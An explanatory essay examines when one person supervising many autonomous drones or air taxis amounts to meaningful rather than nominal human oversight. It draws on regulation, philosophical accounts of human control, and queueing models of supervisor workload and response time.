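# When one person supervising many autonomous aircraft stops being meaningful human oversight

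## How one person supervises many uncrewed aircraft

In remote supervision of uncrewed aircraft, software controls several aircraft at once while a person on the ground watches them and steps in when something goes wrong. Drone-delivery companies already work this way over American suburbs. They call this person a remote pilot in command or an operator, among other titles, but the job is supervision. The supervision ratio, written 1:N, is the number of airborne aircraft assigned to one supervisor, so 1:10 means one person and ten aircraft. When a team shares a fleet, the ratio is written m:N, for m people and N aircraft.

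Aviation law has usually made one person responsible for the safety of each flight. That was simple when the person flew a single aircraft. A person who supervises more aircraft has less attention for each one, and at some ratio may be unable to notice a failure, understand it and act in time, while still being legally responsible. People who work on these systems disagree about what that ratio is and whether there has to be one.

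### Flying out of sight

For most of the past decade, commercial drone pilots stood outdoors and watched their aircraft. In *Remotely piloted aircraft systems* (2024), Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) defines this "visual line of sight" flying as flight in which the pilot can continually see the aircraft well enough to navigate it and keep it clear of others, without binoculars or a telescope. Any other flight is beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS).

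A pilot who cannot see the aircraft needs another way to keep it from hitting things. Detect and avoid is the set of sensors, software and procedures that find conflicting traffic or other hazards and move the aircraft out of the way. For some years US companies also posted visual observers to watch the sky, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since let the larger operators drop them. AVweb's *Drone Delivery Service Wing Gets More Flight Freedom* reports that Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, instead relies during flight on detect-and-avoid technology and ADS-B, a radio signal with which aircraft broadcast their position. Daleo's *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions* reports that the FAA also let Zipline fly without visual observers.

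Without observers, the supervisor can sit anywhere with a data connection. *RPAS In Australian Skies 2026*, a speech by the head of CASA (Spence, 2026), described pilots in Sydney flying aircraft in Western Australia. A supervisor who never touches the controls can still count as a pilot, because CASA defines a remote pilot as the person who either handles the controls or "initiates and monitors the flight", and who is responsible for its safe conduct.

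Drones from different companies also have to avoid one another, and air traffic controllers do not keep them apart at low altitude. Each operator files a plan with a software service, describing the flight as a block of airspace reserved for a period of time. The services compare plans and resolve conflicts before take-off. Flytrex, a delivery company active around Dallas, said in a June 2026 release that nearly 10,000 of its flights a month overlap with other operators' flights and that an automated service coordinates them (sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries*, 2026).

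### A shift at the operations centre

A Zipline delivery shows how much the software does. A shop worker puts the order into a drawer in a pickup structure, which checks its size and weight. The worker also enters a code to call a drone. The drone arrives, lowers a small pod on a line to collect the package, and flies to the address. It hovers there at roughly 300 feet while the pod descends, steers itself with small propellers, and uses cameras to find a safe spot. In Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America's backyards*, a Zipline engineer says the pod can tell flat concrete from a flat swimming pool. After the delivery, the drone plugs itself into a charging dock, which may not be the one it left.

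The supervisor's part in a normal flight is small. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks describes the job at Wing's centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. The system plans its own routes, checks its own health, flags problems and responds to many of them automatically. Supervisors have no joystick and no camera feed from the aircraft. They watch missions, weather and other air traffic, and respond to alerts. One person may handle flights in Virginia or in Texas on the same shift. If an aircraft needs physical handling, for instance because it is badly positioned on its charging pad, the company sends someone who works in that service area.

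NASA and Uber designed a set of screens for supervising multiple drones in 2020. In *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, Smith, Sadler and colleagues showed them to ten experienced pilots, who imagined supervising nine food-delivery drones over San Diego, each on a flight of about 20 minutes. The left-hand screen had a timeline of every aircraft's progress and remaining battery power. The area below the timeline showed each aircraft's system health and whether it was keeping to its filed plan, and had a space for abnormal events. The central screen was a moving map with the routes, the restaurant, the delivery addresses and the base. A supervisor learns about an aircraft almost entirely from displays like these, so a fault that the sensors miss, or that the designers left off the screen, is very hard for the supervisor to find. The pilots asked for information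 on weather, terrain, altitude, airspeed and nearby traffic, and above all for more about the batteries.

Flytrex supervisors need an FAA drone licence and several weeks of approved training so that they can take over an aircraft. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a profile in MIT Technology Review, describes one case in which the wind rose suddenly seconds after a drone took off, and the supervisor, Trevor Wischnewsky, brought it back safely. Weather is the most common hazard in the job, and it is difficult for a person supervising several aircraft because a gust front can hit more than one at once.

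The NASA scenarios included a similar problem. In one, the authorities suddenly closed a piece of airspace, and four of the nine drones had to reroute or return to base within minutes. In the hardest, a battery also failed, bringing the number of affected drones to five. The supervision ratio was 1:9 throughout, but the number of aircraft that needed a decision went from none to five. The ratio is based on the number of aircraft in the air, not on how many are likely to need help at the same time.

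### Approving an action and watching for trouble

Two people who each supervise the same number of aircraft can have quite different jobs. In one arrangement, the software proposes an action, such as a new route around closed airspace, and waits for the person to approve it. In the other, the software acts on its own while the person watches and may override it. Wing's description fits the second arrangement, since it says individual flights "do not require human interaction".

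Whether an aircraft needs approval before it acts determines what happens when the supervisor is busy or has stopped paying attention. If it needs approval, it has to wait, which can itself be dangerous, but the delay is visible as a queue of unanswered requests. Otherwise it carries on, and if its decisions are right, even a month of good flights doesn't show whether the supervisor was paying attention.

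The pilots in the NASA study thought software should hold speed, altitude and stability, while a human should monitor and have the final say, with the power to approve, deny or override. Yet when Smith and colleagues asked how much automation they would be comfortable with, the typical answer fell between "conditional" and "high". Under the study's definition of conditional automation, the operator need not monitor the environment but must be ready to take control at all times. This is demanding, because an operator who has not been monitoring must find out what is happening before being ready to take control.

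Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and predicting what comes next. If a drone's battery is draining too fast, the supervisor first perceives the falling figure on the timeline. The supervisor then understands that the headwind does not explain the drop and that a cell has probably failed. Finally, the supervisor predicts that the aircraft will not reach its dock and works out which open ground it can still reach. An alert can supply the first level with almost no effort from the supervisor, whose job is to provide the other two, which take time.

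Smith and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that a supervisor of many aircraft needs this awareness of each vehicle and of the whole picture. Moving between the two hurts performance because people respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, though a cue that prepares them for the switch can reduce the effect. In earlier experiments, operators struggled to process information from separate sources with as few as two to four vehicles. But they were also controlling the vehicles, so the result is weak evidence about a person who only has to watch nine that fly themselves.

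### Ratios approved, flown and planned

Published ratios of aircraft to supervisors may refer to the maximum a regulator permits, the number a supervisor actually has in the air, or the number a company hopes to reach. A company may work well below the permitted maximum.

In the United States, flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) required one pilot per aircraft unless the operator also held a separate waiver for multiple aircraft (Robotics & Automation News, 2025). A general US rule for BVLOS flights, Part 108, is still a proposal, with the final version due on December 7, 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). In Australia, CASA's *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024) sets out the procedure for getting approval to fly several aircraft per pilot. CASA had granted such approvals before it published that guidance.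 In May 2022, the Melbourne company Swoop Aero announced permission to fly up to five drones per pilot BVLOS, according to *Local drone firm wins approval to operate 5 drones per one pilot* (Dowling, 2022).

Flytrex provides the clearest public figure for a ratio flown in practice in 2026. Wischnewsky has up to ten drones on watch at the busiest moments, so the usual number is lower. In 2019, when the company flew with one person per drone, its chief executive, Yariv Bash, told Mims (2019) that one person would eventually handle a dozen, but that for at least another decade a human would have to pay attention to each drone for its entire flight. The first forecast has nearly come true, but the second is harder to reconcile with a ratio of 1:10, because a supervisor who divided attention equally among ten aircraft would have six seconds a minute for each. With fifty aircraft, the supervisor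 would have little more than one second a minute for each.

The largest operators are less specific about how many aircraft each person supervises. Blanks refers to "multiple simultaneous flights across entire service areas" and gives no number. Wing makes thousands of deliveries a day and has passed one million in total, by its own count, reported in DroneXL. Zipline also makes thousands a day and, as Scientific American reports, manages all its US flights from two centres. Amazon's Prime Air plans to reach nearly 500 US cities and towns by the end of 2026. These figures don't give the number of aircraft per supervisor, because they leave out how many supervisors are on duty and how long each flight lasts.

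In July 2026 the FAA finished a national environmental review that covers hubs with up to 1,150 deliveries on an average day, most of them between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., according to DroneXL's *How a drone delivery hub gets approved* (2026). Spread evenly over those 15 hours, that is about 77 deliveries an hour. If each flight takes 20 minutes, as in the NASA scenario, about 26 aircraft are in the air at once on average, with more at dinner time. A hub that busy would need three supervisors at a ratio of one person to 10 aircraft, but at one to 50, one person could supervise nearly two such hubs.

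Larger aircraft are much further from this. AirPro News' *FAA Completes First Remotely Piloted eVTOL Cargo Flight* (2026) reported that the manufacturer Elroy Air, the FAA and the state of Louisiana completed a first demonstration of a remotely piloted hybrid-electric cargo aircraft on August 31, 2026. This one demonstration does not show how many such aircraft one person could supervise. Air taxis are at an even earlier stage, and the licensing rules that Spence says CASA is preparing for passenger flights are for piloted ones.

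*Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, a NASA white paper (Lacher, 2025), says only that the new aircraft "may eventually" become autonomous enough for one remote pilot or a small team to operate many. One obstacle is that pilots in controlled airspace talk to air traffic controllers by voice radio, and a person can hold only one conversation at a time. Experts who contributed to the paper discussed ways to reduce the need for those conversations and to move an aircraft from shared supervision to a dedicated pilot. They wanted more research and testing before recommending anything.

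### Five, fifty or never

The ten experienced pilots in the NASA study gave opinions on how many aircraft one person could manage, ranging from 5 to 20 and averaging 13. The researchers led them through slides at a leisurely pace, and the pilots never had to handle an emergency under time pressure. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this probably affected the pilots' ratings. Oregon State University and Wing have since tested the question experimentally.

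A NASA-sponsored working group initially focused on the ratio of supervisors to aircraft but has moved away from it. Commercial UAV News reports that the group found the safe number of aircraft per person depends on traffic density, the size of the area the person watches and the person's exact tasks. Research presented to the group in 2025 found that communication requirements were the main source of workload, ahead of the number of aircraft. On this view, one person could comfortably supervise 30 aircraft in one operation but be overloaded by five in another, so a single legal limit would be wrong for both.

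Wing's position implies no obvious limit on how many aircraft one person can supervise. If the aircraft fly safely without human help, adding more doesn't reduce safety, and Blanks expects one operator to manage "ever greater areas of responsibility". This is a reasonable argument for high ratios, but the less a flight needs the supervisor, the less the supervisor contributes to its safety, and that is already true at 1:10. The argument then depends on the rare flights that do need someone, and on whether the supervisor can respond in time. One of the NASA pilots saw this as a matter of liability, saying that whoever makes the decision may have to answer for what goes wrong, and that "if I'm unable to affect the outcome, then I have no meaningful control."

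## What separates meaningful oversight from nominal oversight

The NASA pilot who spoke of having "no meaningful control" echoed a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments wanted more than an operator's presence. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that presence proved insufficient because operators often have incomplete information and little time, and tend to accept whatever the system proposes. A supervisor of ten delivery drones can have all of these problems at once.

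Oversight is meaningful when the supervisor can notice a failure, understand it and change the outcome in time. It is nominal when the law or the company holds someone responsible who cannot do all three. This definition draws on two philosophical accounts, one of how people control an automated system and one of what the person watching it needs.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing. The paper extends a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to cases in which a machine is part of the decision process. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it came from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own.

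Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. For example, the designers and operators of a delivery drone have a strong reason not to lower a package onto a child. The drone tracks that reason if it would hold the package whenever a child was below and release it when the lawn was clear. A thousand deliveries to empty lawns don't establish this, because the drone may be responding to something else that usually accompanies an empty lawn. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

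Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one designer or user who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An earlier choice can make someone responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink. Likewise, pilots who find that a collision-avoidance system leaves them no way to act may be responsible if they failed to check it beforehand. If they did check, and the fault lay with an engineer or an inspector, that person is responsible instead.

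The same person has to both understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so neither group meets the condition. A drone company could have the same problem if its engineers knew that navigation was unreliable near tall buildings but assumed the supervisors would deal with it, and the supervisors didn't know about it.

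### What the person watching needs

People far from the operations centre can satisfy both tracking and tracing, so these conditions say little about the supervisor. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the individual. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and take its main purpose to be reducing risk. On their account, a person needs four things to do that:

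- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do and when;
- self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out;
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Requiring causal power rules out what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Their example of lost self-control closely resembles drone supervision. Overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering. That person fails the self-control condition without being lazy or careless, and hiring someone more diligent may not fix the problem.

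On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. A supervisor who lacked any one of them would not be morally responsible for failing to prevent a crash. The law may still hold that person responsible, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their definition with legal ones.

For a fleet supervisor, the conditions lead to four questions about any failure: would they notice it, would they understand it, do they have a command that helps, and would that command take effect in time? Noticing and understanding both depend on knowledge, but they are separate levels of situation awareness. Timing is part of causal power, because a command that would have worked a minute ago may be useless now. Self-control affects all four answers, because a supervisor whose mind has wandered will be late at each step or miss the problem entirely.

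*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervention succeeds only if the overseer is able to act and a workable action exists.

Intentions don't have a separate question here because a supervisor who is indifferent to safety is a problem however many aircraft they supervise. Employers can still weaken good intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may hold back from overriding when they doubt they could justify it. A supervisor who has to explain each cancelled delivery therefore has a reason to delay cancelling.

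All four questions are about what the supervisor could do if something went wrong. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that attentive watching has value even when the overseer rightly does nothing, because they would have prevented a bad outcome if one had been developing. But someone who approves every request without judging it provides no oversight, even if no aircraft can move without that approval.

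### An aircraft drifting off its route

Suppose a satellite navigation error makes a drone drift at five metres a second towards a construction crane 200 metres away. The drone will hit the crane in 40 seconds, and its supervisor has nine other aircraft in the air.

A supervisor may not notice that a drone has left its planned route. If the map shows each aircraft at the position estimated by its own software, an error in that estimate can keep the symbol on the route while the drone flies off it. Wing's supervisors have no camera feed, so if their map works this way, nothing on the screen would look wrong.

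Now suppose a radar on the ground picks up the drift and the map shows it. The supervisor can see the drone leaving its route but may not understand why. Drones also leave their routes for good reasons, such as avoiding a helicopter, and on a map drift and avoidance can look alike. A supervisor who mistakes the drift for avoidance will leave the drone alone, which would be the right decision if it really were avoiding something.

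A supervisor who identifies the fault still needs a command that doesn't depend on the failed part. "Return to base" and "hold position" work for most problems, but both rely on the aircraft's estimate of its position, so they aren't real options when that estimate is wrong. An immediate descent might help if the aircraft can descend without satellite navigation and the ground below is clear.

The supervisor also needs enough time to act. If the supervisor takes 15 seconds to notice the drift, 20 to work out the cause and 10 to select and confirm a descent, the command goes out after 45 seconds. That is five seconds after the drone hits the crane, even though the supervisor made every decision correctly.

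Failure at any step is enough to lose the aircraft. Suppose the supervisor has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps, provided the earlier ones succeeded. The chance of saving the aircraft is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. A better display that ensured the supervisor noticed the problem would raise it to about 73 per cent. If no useful command exists, the chance is zero however alert the supervisor is.

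Sterz and colleagues regard effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A 66 per cent chance of saving an aircraft is worth having, but it would not justify claiming that the flight is safe. Intermediate cases like this are hard to classify, but when a supervisor has almost no chance of preventing a certain kind of accident, oversight is fairly clearly nominal for that kind of accident, even if the same supervisor could handle a slowly draining battery.

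### One flight and the whole fleet

A person who can't control an event as it happens may still be able to influence it beforehand. Baum and Laux give the example of a car with automatic emergency braking. The brakes act too quickly for the driver to correct them, but a driver who can adjust their sensitivity in advance has some influence over what they do. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, and distinguish it from watching in real time and from reviewing records afterwards to change how the system behaves in future. Similarly, a supervisor can hardly improve on a drone's last-second swerve around another aircraft as it happens, but someone at the company can decide in advance how much distance the drone should keep.

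Stopping launches protects the fleet but does nothing for the drone drifting towards the crane. If the error came from a software update that every aircraft installed overnight, though, grounding the fleet matters more than saving that one drone, and the supervisor has longer to do it. The busiest hub in the FAA's environmental review would make about 77 deliveries an hour, or one launch roughly every 47 seconds. A supervisor who took ten minutes to realise that the whole fleet had a problem would let about 13 more aircraft take off. That delay is serious, and too long to save the first drone, but stopping launches then would still prevent most of the day's remaining flights.

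The four questions also apply to the fleet, where the answers can be quite different. Noticing a fleet-wide fault means noticing a pattern, and Gaube and colleagues observe that some warning signs appear only when data are combined. If three supervisors watch ten aircraft each, each might see one odd drift and dismiss it, whereas one supervisor watching all thirty would have the three drifts on the same screen. A higher ratio could therefore improve oversight of the fleet while making oversight of each flight worse. A company's claim to have "human oversight" means little unless the company specifies whether it means oversight of the fleet or of each flight.

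Companies can also divide the work between people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which means correcting individual actions, from systemic oversight, which means looking for problems across many cases and changing the system. They add a compliance layer to enforce legal and contractual duties. The proposed Part 108 rule divides the work similarly. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, certified operators would need flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security. Flight coordinators would do the job that supervisors at Wing and Flytrex do now. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. The final rule has been under regulatory review since July 10, Ryan reports, so these roles could still change.

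Dividing the work makes sense, but it can separate the person who sees a problem from the person who can act on it. If the flight coordinator spots the third drift but only the operations supervisor, who isn't watching, can stop launches, neither alone has meaningful oversight of the fleet. Together they have it only if the coordinator's warning reaches the supervisor in time.

### Good design with nobody watching

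One objection is that this account overstates the supervisor's importance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the reasons a system tracks may instead belong to designers, programmers or legislators. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* says this kind of control depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour agrees with its controllers' reasons, and puts less emphasis on a direct operational link. Engineers can also simplify the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists, and the equivalent for drones would be airspace closed to other aircraft. On this view, a well-designed fleet could be under meaningful human control with nobody in the operations centre.

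The objection is correct about control of the system, but human oversight is a narrower matter. A flight under nominal oversight can still be safe, but its safety comes from something other than the overseer, usually the design, and regulators should look there for evidence of it. Responsibility should then rest with the people who understood and approved the design. Gaube and colleagues warn that the overseer can otherwise become a scapegoat, a position the researcher Madeleine Elish named the "moral crumple zone".

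An experiment with a simulated delivery drone supports part of the objection. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 274 people who each watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each video an alarm announced a critical situation. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last video every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

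Participants with only one available action chose more accurately and faster than the others, but they also felt less responsible for the crash, less knowledgeable and less connected to its cause. Having two choices instead of six made no significant difference to accuracy or felt responsibility. The improvement appeared only when participants had no real choice, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

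The simulated AI was always right in the nine videos that counted towards accuracy, so following it could only help. If a real system greyed out the one safe action, following it would cause a crash. The drifting drone is a case like this, because its software is acting on a false position. Engineers can automate a response to every fault they foresee, which leaves the supervisor with the faults they didn't foresee. Good design makes the supervisor unnecessary only if few such faults remain, or if the supervisor couldn't do anything about them.

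### Learning and reporting

A supervisor who always acts too late may still be useful. Suppose three drones drift near the same glass tower in a week, and the supervisor reports it. Engineers find that the building reflects satellite signals, and they move the route. The supervisor saved none of the three aircraft but made later flights safer.

Researchers disagree about whether this counts as oversight. Sterz and colleagues say that monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions are separate tasks, even when the same person does them. Gaube and colleagues take a broader view, in which a front-line operator who cannot deal with a risk contributes to oversight by passing it to someone who can. The broader view suits a fleet better, since a report can change what happens to hundreds of later flights. But the four questions still apply. A report is useful only if someone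 reads it, understands it, has the authority to move the route, and does so before another drone reaches the tower.

Reporting cannot replace oversight of each flight, because changing the route next week does not protect the people under today's drone. Most of this learning also doesn't require anyone to watch live. An analyst could find the three drifts afterwards from the flight records, and could check every flight, including those the supervisor wasn't watching. The live supervisor's advantage is speed, which matters most when a fault is likely to recur within hours.

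## How long an aircraft waits for the supervisor's attention

The 45-second response time in the crane example assumes that the supervisor is free when the drift begins. If another of the ten drones has just reported a failing battery, the drifting one has to wait, because a person can handle only one such problem at a time. Requests for the supervisor's attention therefore form a queue, which can be described with the same mathematics as a queue of customers at a shop with one till.

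### Fan-out

Robotics researchers often estimate how many machines one person can handle with a ratio called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Stephen Wood described in 2004. It divides activity time, the average interval between the moments when a machine needs someone, by interaction time, the average time the person then spends on it:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, one person can supervise 10 drones, a number called the fan-out. While the supervisor attends to one drone, the other nine operate without the supervisor's attention.

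Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, calculated fan-out for simulated drones inspecting buildings. Each drone needed relaunching after a charge about every 526 seconds, and each relaunch took the supervisor 5 seconds. In an average seven-minute session, each drone also had a 40 per cent chance of losing its satellite position, which took 38 seconds to resolve, and a 40 per cent chance of needing a new route, which took 51 seconds. Each drone therefore needed one interaction every 263 seconds, lasting 24.8 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6.

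With 10.6 drones, however, the supervisor would be busy every second of the shift. That works only if each drone needs help exactly when the supervisor finishes with the previous one. Real problems come in bunches with gaps between them, and the supervisor can't use the gaps to fix faults that haven't happened yet. Fan-out doesn't account for the resulting waits, or for the time needed to switch between aircraft unless the researcher adds it to the interaction time. Xu and colleagues added five seconds for the supervisor to understand the situation before taking manual control, and they still call 10.6 an upper bound.

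Six experienced drone pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in a simulation, which froze three times in each session while they answered questions about what was going on. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score for awareness of the drones' state was 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Six pilots are too few for precise figures, but awareness had already dropped at ten drones, a number within the limit given by the fan-out estimate. By the same estimate, fifteen drones create about 1.4 seconds of work every second. The pilots managed by leaving some of it undone. One said that with a large fleet he stopped trying to improve the routes and just tried to keep every drone safe.

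### Waiting time and utilisation

To estimate the wait itself, two NASA researchers, Saephan and Sadler, in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, used a standard model of a queue with one server. Tasks arrive at random at an average rate λ (lambda), and the supervisor, when busy, completes them at an average rate μ (mu). Utilisation, ρ (rho), is the share of the time that the supervisor is busy:

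ρ = λ/μ

The average wait before a task gets any attention is ρ/(μ − λ), and the average number of tasks waiting is ρ²/(1 − ρ).

Suppose each task takes 14 seconds on average, about the length of a radio call. If the supervisor is busy 40 per cent of the time, a task waits about 9 seconds. At 70 per cent it waits 33 seconds, and at 90 per cent it waits 126 seconds, with about eight tasks in the queue. The wait grows steeply because the supervisor can clear a backlog only in spare time, and has very little at 90 per cent. A company that adds aircraft gradually may see hardly any change in the wait for a long time, then a sudden increase.

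Near the top of this range, adding a few seconds to each task makes the average wait much longer. Saephan and Sadler assume that the supervisor moves from one task to the next instantly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If finding the next aircraft on the screen and recalling what it was doing takes three seconds, each task takes 17 seconds instead of 14. With the same number of tasks, utilisation rises from 70 to 85 per cent and the average wait rises from 33 to 96 seconds.

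Better software can shorten the time it takes to switch between aircraft. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, by Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, describes a NASA trial in which one researcher controlled a real drone and a simulated one at the same time. The team wanted to switch aircraft with a single click, without pop-up alerts getting in the way. They also wanted the software to make the operator confirm which aircraft was selected before sending any command. Confirming takes a moment, but it guards against sending a command to the wrong aircraft.

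False alarms also join the queue. Pilots who used the same software to fly single drones complained of several nuisance alerts per flight. If a supervisor was busy 40 per cent of the time and false alarms doubled the number of alerts, each taking as long to check as a real one, the supervisor would be busy 80 per cent of the time and the wait would rise from 9 seconds to 56.

### Radio calls for four and twelve air taxis

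Saephan and Sadler took their task times from an experiment in September 2022. Twelve licensed pilots, averaging about 5,000 flying hours, supervised either four or twelve simulated air taxis between San Jose airport and the San Francisco waterfront. A northbound flight needed seven radio calls to four control towers, for example to request departure or permission to cross the airspace around San Francisco International. With twelve aircraft, the pilots rated their workload near the top of the scale. Even with four, they often made errors such as using the wrong callsign or frequency.

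The recordings yielded 1,075 usable calls. They averaged 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 with twelve, so the pilots sped up only slightly with the larger fleet. Saephan and Sadler then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each fleet size from four to twelve, counted how often calls came due, and put the results into the queueing formulas.

| Air taxis | Time busy with calls | Average wait | Calls that start at once |
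|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 s | 72% |
| 6 | 42% | 10 s | 58% |
| 8 | 55% | 17 s | 45% |
| 10 | 68% | 30 s | 32% |
| 12 | 80% | 56 s | 20% |

Adding two aircraft lengthens the wait by about five seconds when the supervisor already has four, and by 27 seconds when the supervisor has ten. In one simulated run with twelve aircraft, the supervisor had to talk for eleven and a half minutes without a break. An air taxi needs permission to enter the airspace around San Francisco International, so it may have to slow down or turn away if its call is still in the queue.

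Saephan and Sadler cite earlier research in which operators performed worse when they were busy less than 40 per cent or more than 70 per cent of the time. By that standard, one person with no other tasks could handle the radio calls of six to ten air taxis. Saephan and Sadler trace the upper limit to work from 1978 and 1980, including a study of air traffic controllers, and say it is unclear whether it applies to supervising fleets like these. The lower limit may matter more for delivery drones, which rarely need attention and could leave a supervisor idle for most of a shift.

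### Short tasks and long ones

The waits in the table are probably overestimates for radio calls. The formula assumes that the standard deviation of task lengths is as large as their average. The real calls varied much less in length, with a standard deviation of about five seconds. Allowing for this reduces the average wait at 70 per cent utilisation from 33 seconds to about 18.

Emergencies are likely to vary in length much more than radio calls. Suppose that 95 per cent of a supervisor's tasks take 5 seconds, and the remaining 5 per cent, such as finding somewhere to land a failing aircraft, take just over three minutes. The average task still takes 14 seconds and the supervisor is still busy 70 per cent of the time, but the average wait is now about 145 seconds, because everything that arrives during a long task has to wait for it to end.

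A tool can save the supervisor time and still make aircraft wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that AI can shorten the average task while lengthening the average wait, if it makes task lengths vary enough. Software that diagnoses faults could have this effect if it were usually right but occasionally left the supervisor pursuing a wrong diagnosis for several minutes.

Moving urgent alarms to the front of the queue greatly shortens their wait, though they may still have to wait for the supervisor to finish the current task. At 70 per cent utilisation with the original 14-second tasks, an urgent alarm waits about 10 seconds on average. With the mixture of short and long tasks, it waits about 43 seconds. An alarm that interrupts the current task doesn't wait at all.

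Interrupting also creates a difficulty, because the supervisor has to return to the first aircraft later and remember where things stood. In *NASA Study*, slides for an experiment on this problem, Chancey and Politowicz (2024) review the earlier evidence, which is mixed. Several experiments found that interrupted students knew less about the situation, but one with expert operators found no significant difference. Priority also depends on the software recognising an emergency. If it lists the drift towards the crane as a routine departure from the route, the drone waits in line with everything else.

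### Sharing the queue

Companies can also shorten the wait by having several supervisors share one fleet, so that a request goes to whoever is free. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024) make the strongest case for this in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*. They reconstructed a day of traffic at 1,097 motorway merge points in three California counties, and assumed that a remote supervisor had to watch an automated car merge whenever another vehicle might be close enough to hit it. They found that the cars needed over 99 per cent fewer supervisors than with one in every car.

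For planning, they use a formula for the share of requests that arrive when nobody is free. With k supervisors and a total workload of a = λ/μ, that share is

(aᵏ/k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

One supervisor with a workload of 0.7 would miss 41 per cent of requests. Ten supervisors sharing ten times that workload would miss 8 per cent, although the number of vehicles per supervisor would be the same.

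Merging suits this arrangement unusually well because engineers know where the slip roads are, so the software can call for a supervisor shortly before the car arrives. A drone with a failing battery gives no such notice, and whoever takes the request may know nothing about that aircraft. NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia plans to use a second person differently in its own multi-aircraft flights. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), the operators would hand over an "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person could concentrate on it. The handover also takes time, but afterwards the healthy aircraft no longer have to wait for a long emergency to end before they get attention.

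### Counting exceptions instead of aircraft

An aircraft joins the queue only when it needs help, so it may be better to count exceptions, meaning events that require a human, rather than aircraft. Aptima reports that part of the NASA-sponsored working group now discusses an m:E:N ratio, where E stands for exceptions.

The queueing model supports this. The arrival rate λ is the number of aircraft multiplied by how often each one needs attention. In the NASA simulation, each air taxi needed about 17 radio calls an hour, so ten of them kept a supervisor busy for nearly 70 per cent of the time. If each aircraft needed only one 14-second task an hour, it would take 180 aircraft to keep the supervisor as busy. The argument also fits Oregon State University's trials with Wing, in which adding aircraft made little difference to workload.

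A low workload does not guarantee a quick response. Suppose each aircraft has an exception once every ten flight hours, and each exception takes three minutes to handle on average. A supervisor with 20 aircraft is busy only 10 per cent of the time, but one exception in ten will arrive while the supervisor is dealing with another, and will wait an average of 3 minutes 20 seconds. With 50 aircraft, one in four will have to wait, for an average of four minutes.

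These figures also assume that exceptions arise independently, but bad weather or a faulty software update can affect many aircraft at once. In the hardest of NASA's food-delivery scenarios, five of the nine drones needed help together. Even if the supervisor had been idle until then and each drone took only 14 seconds, the last would wait 56 seconds. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which studies robots learning to handle objects such as test tubes, estimates that one person supervising ten robots would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, but similarly cautions that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

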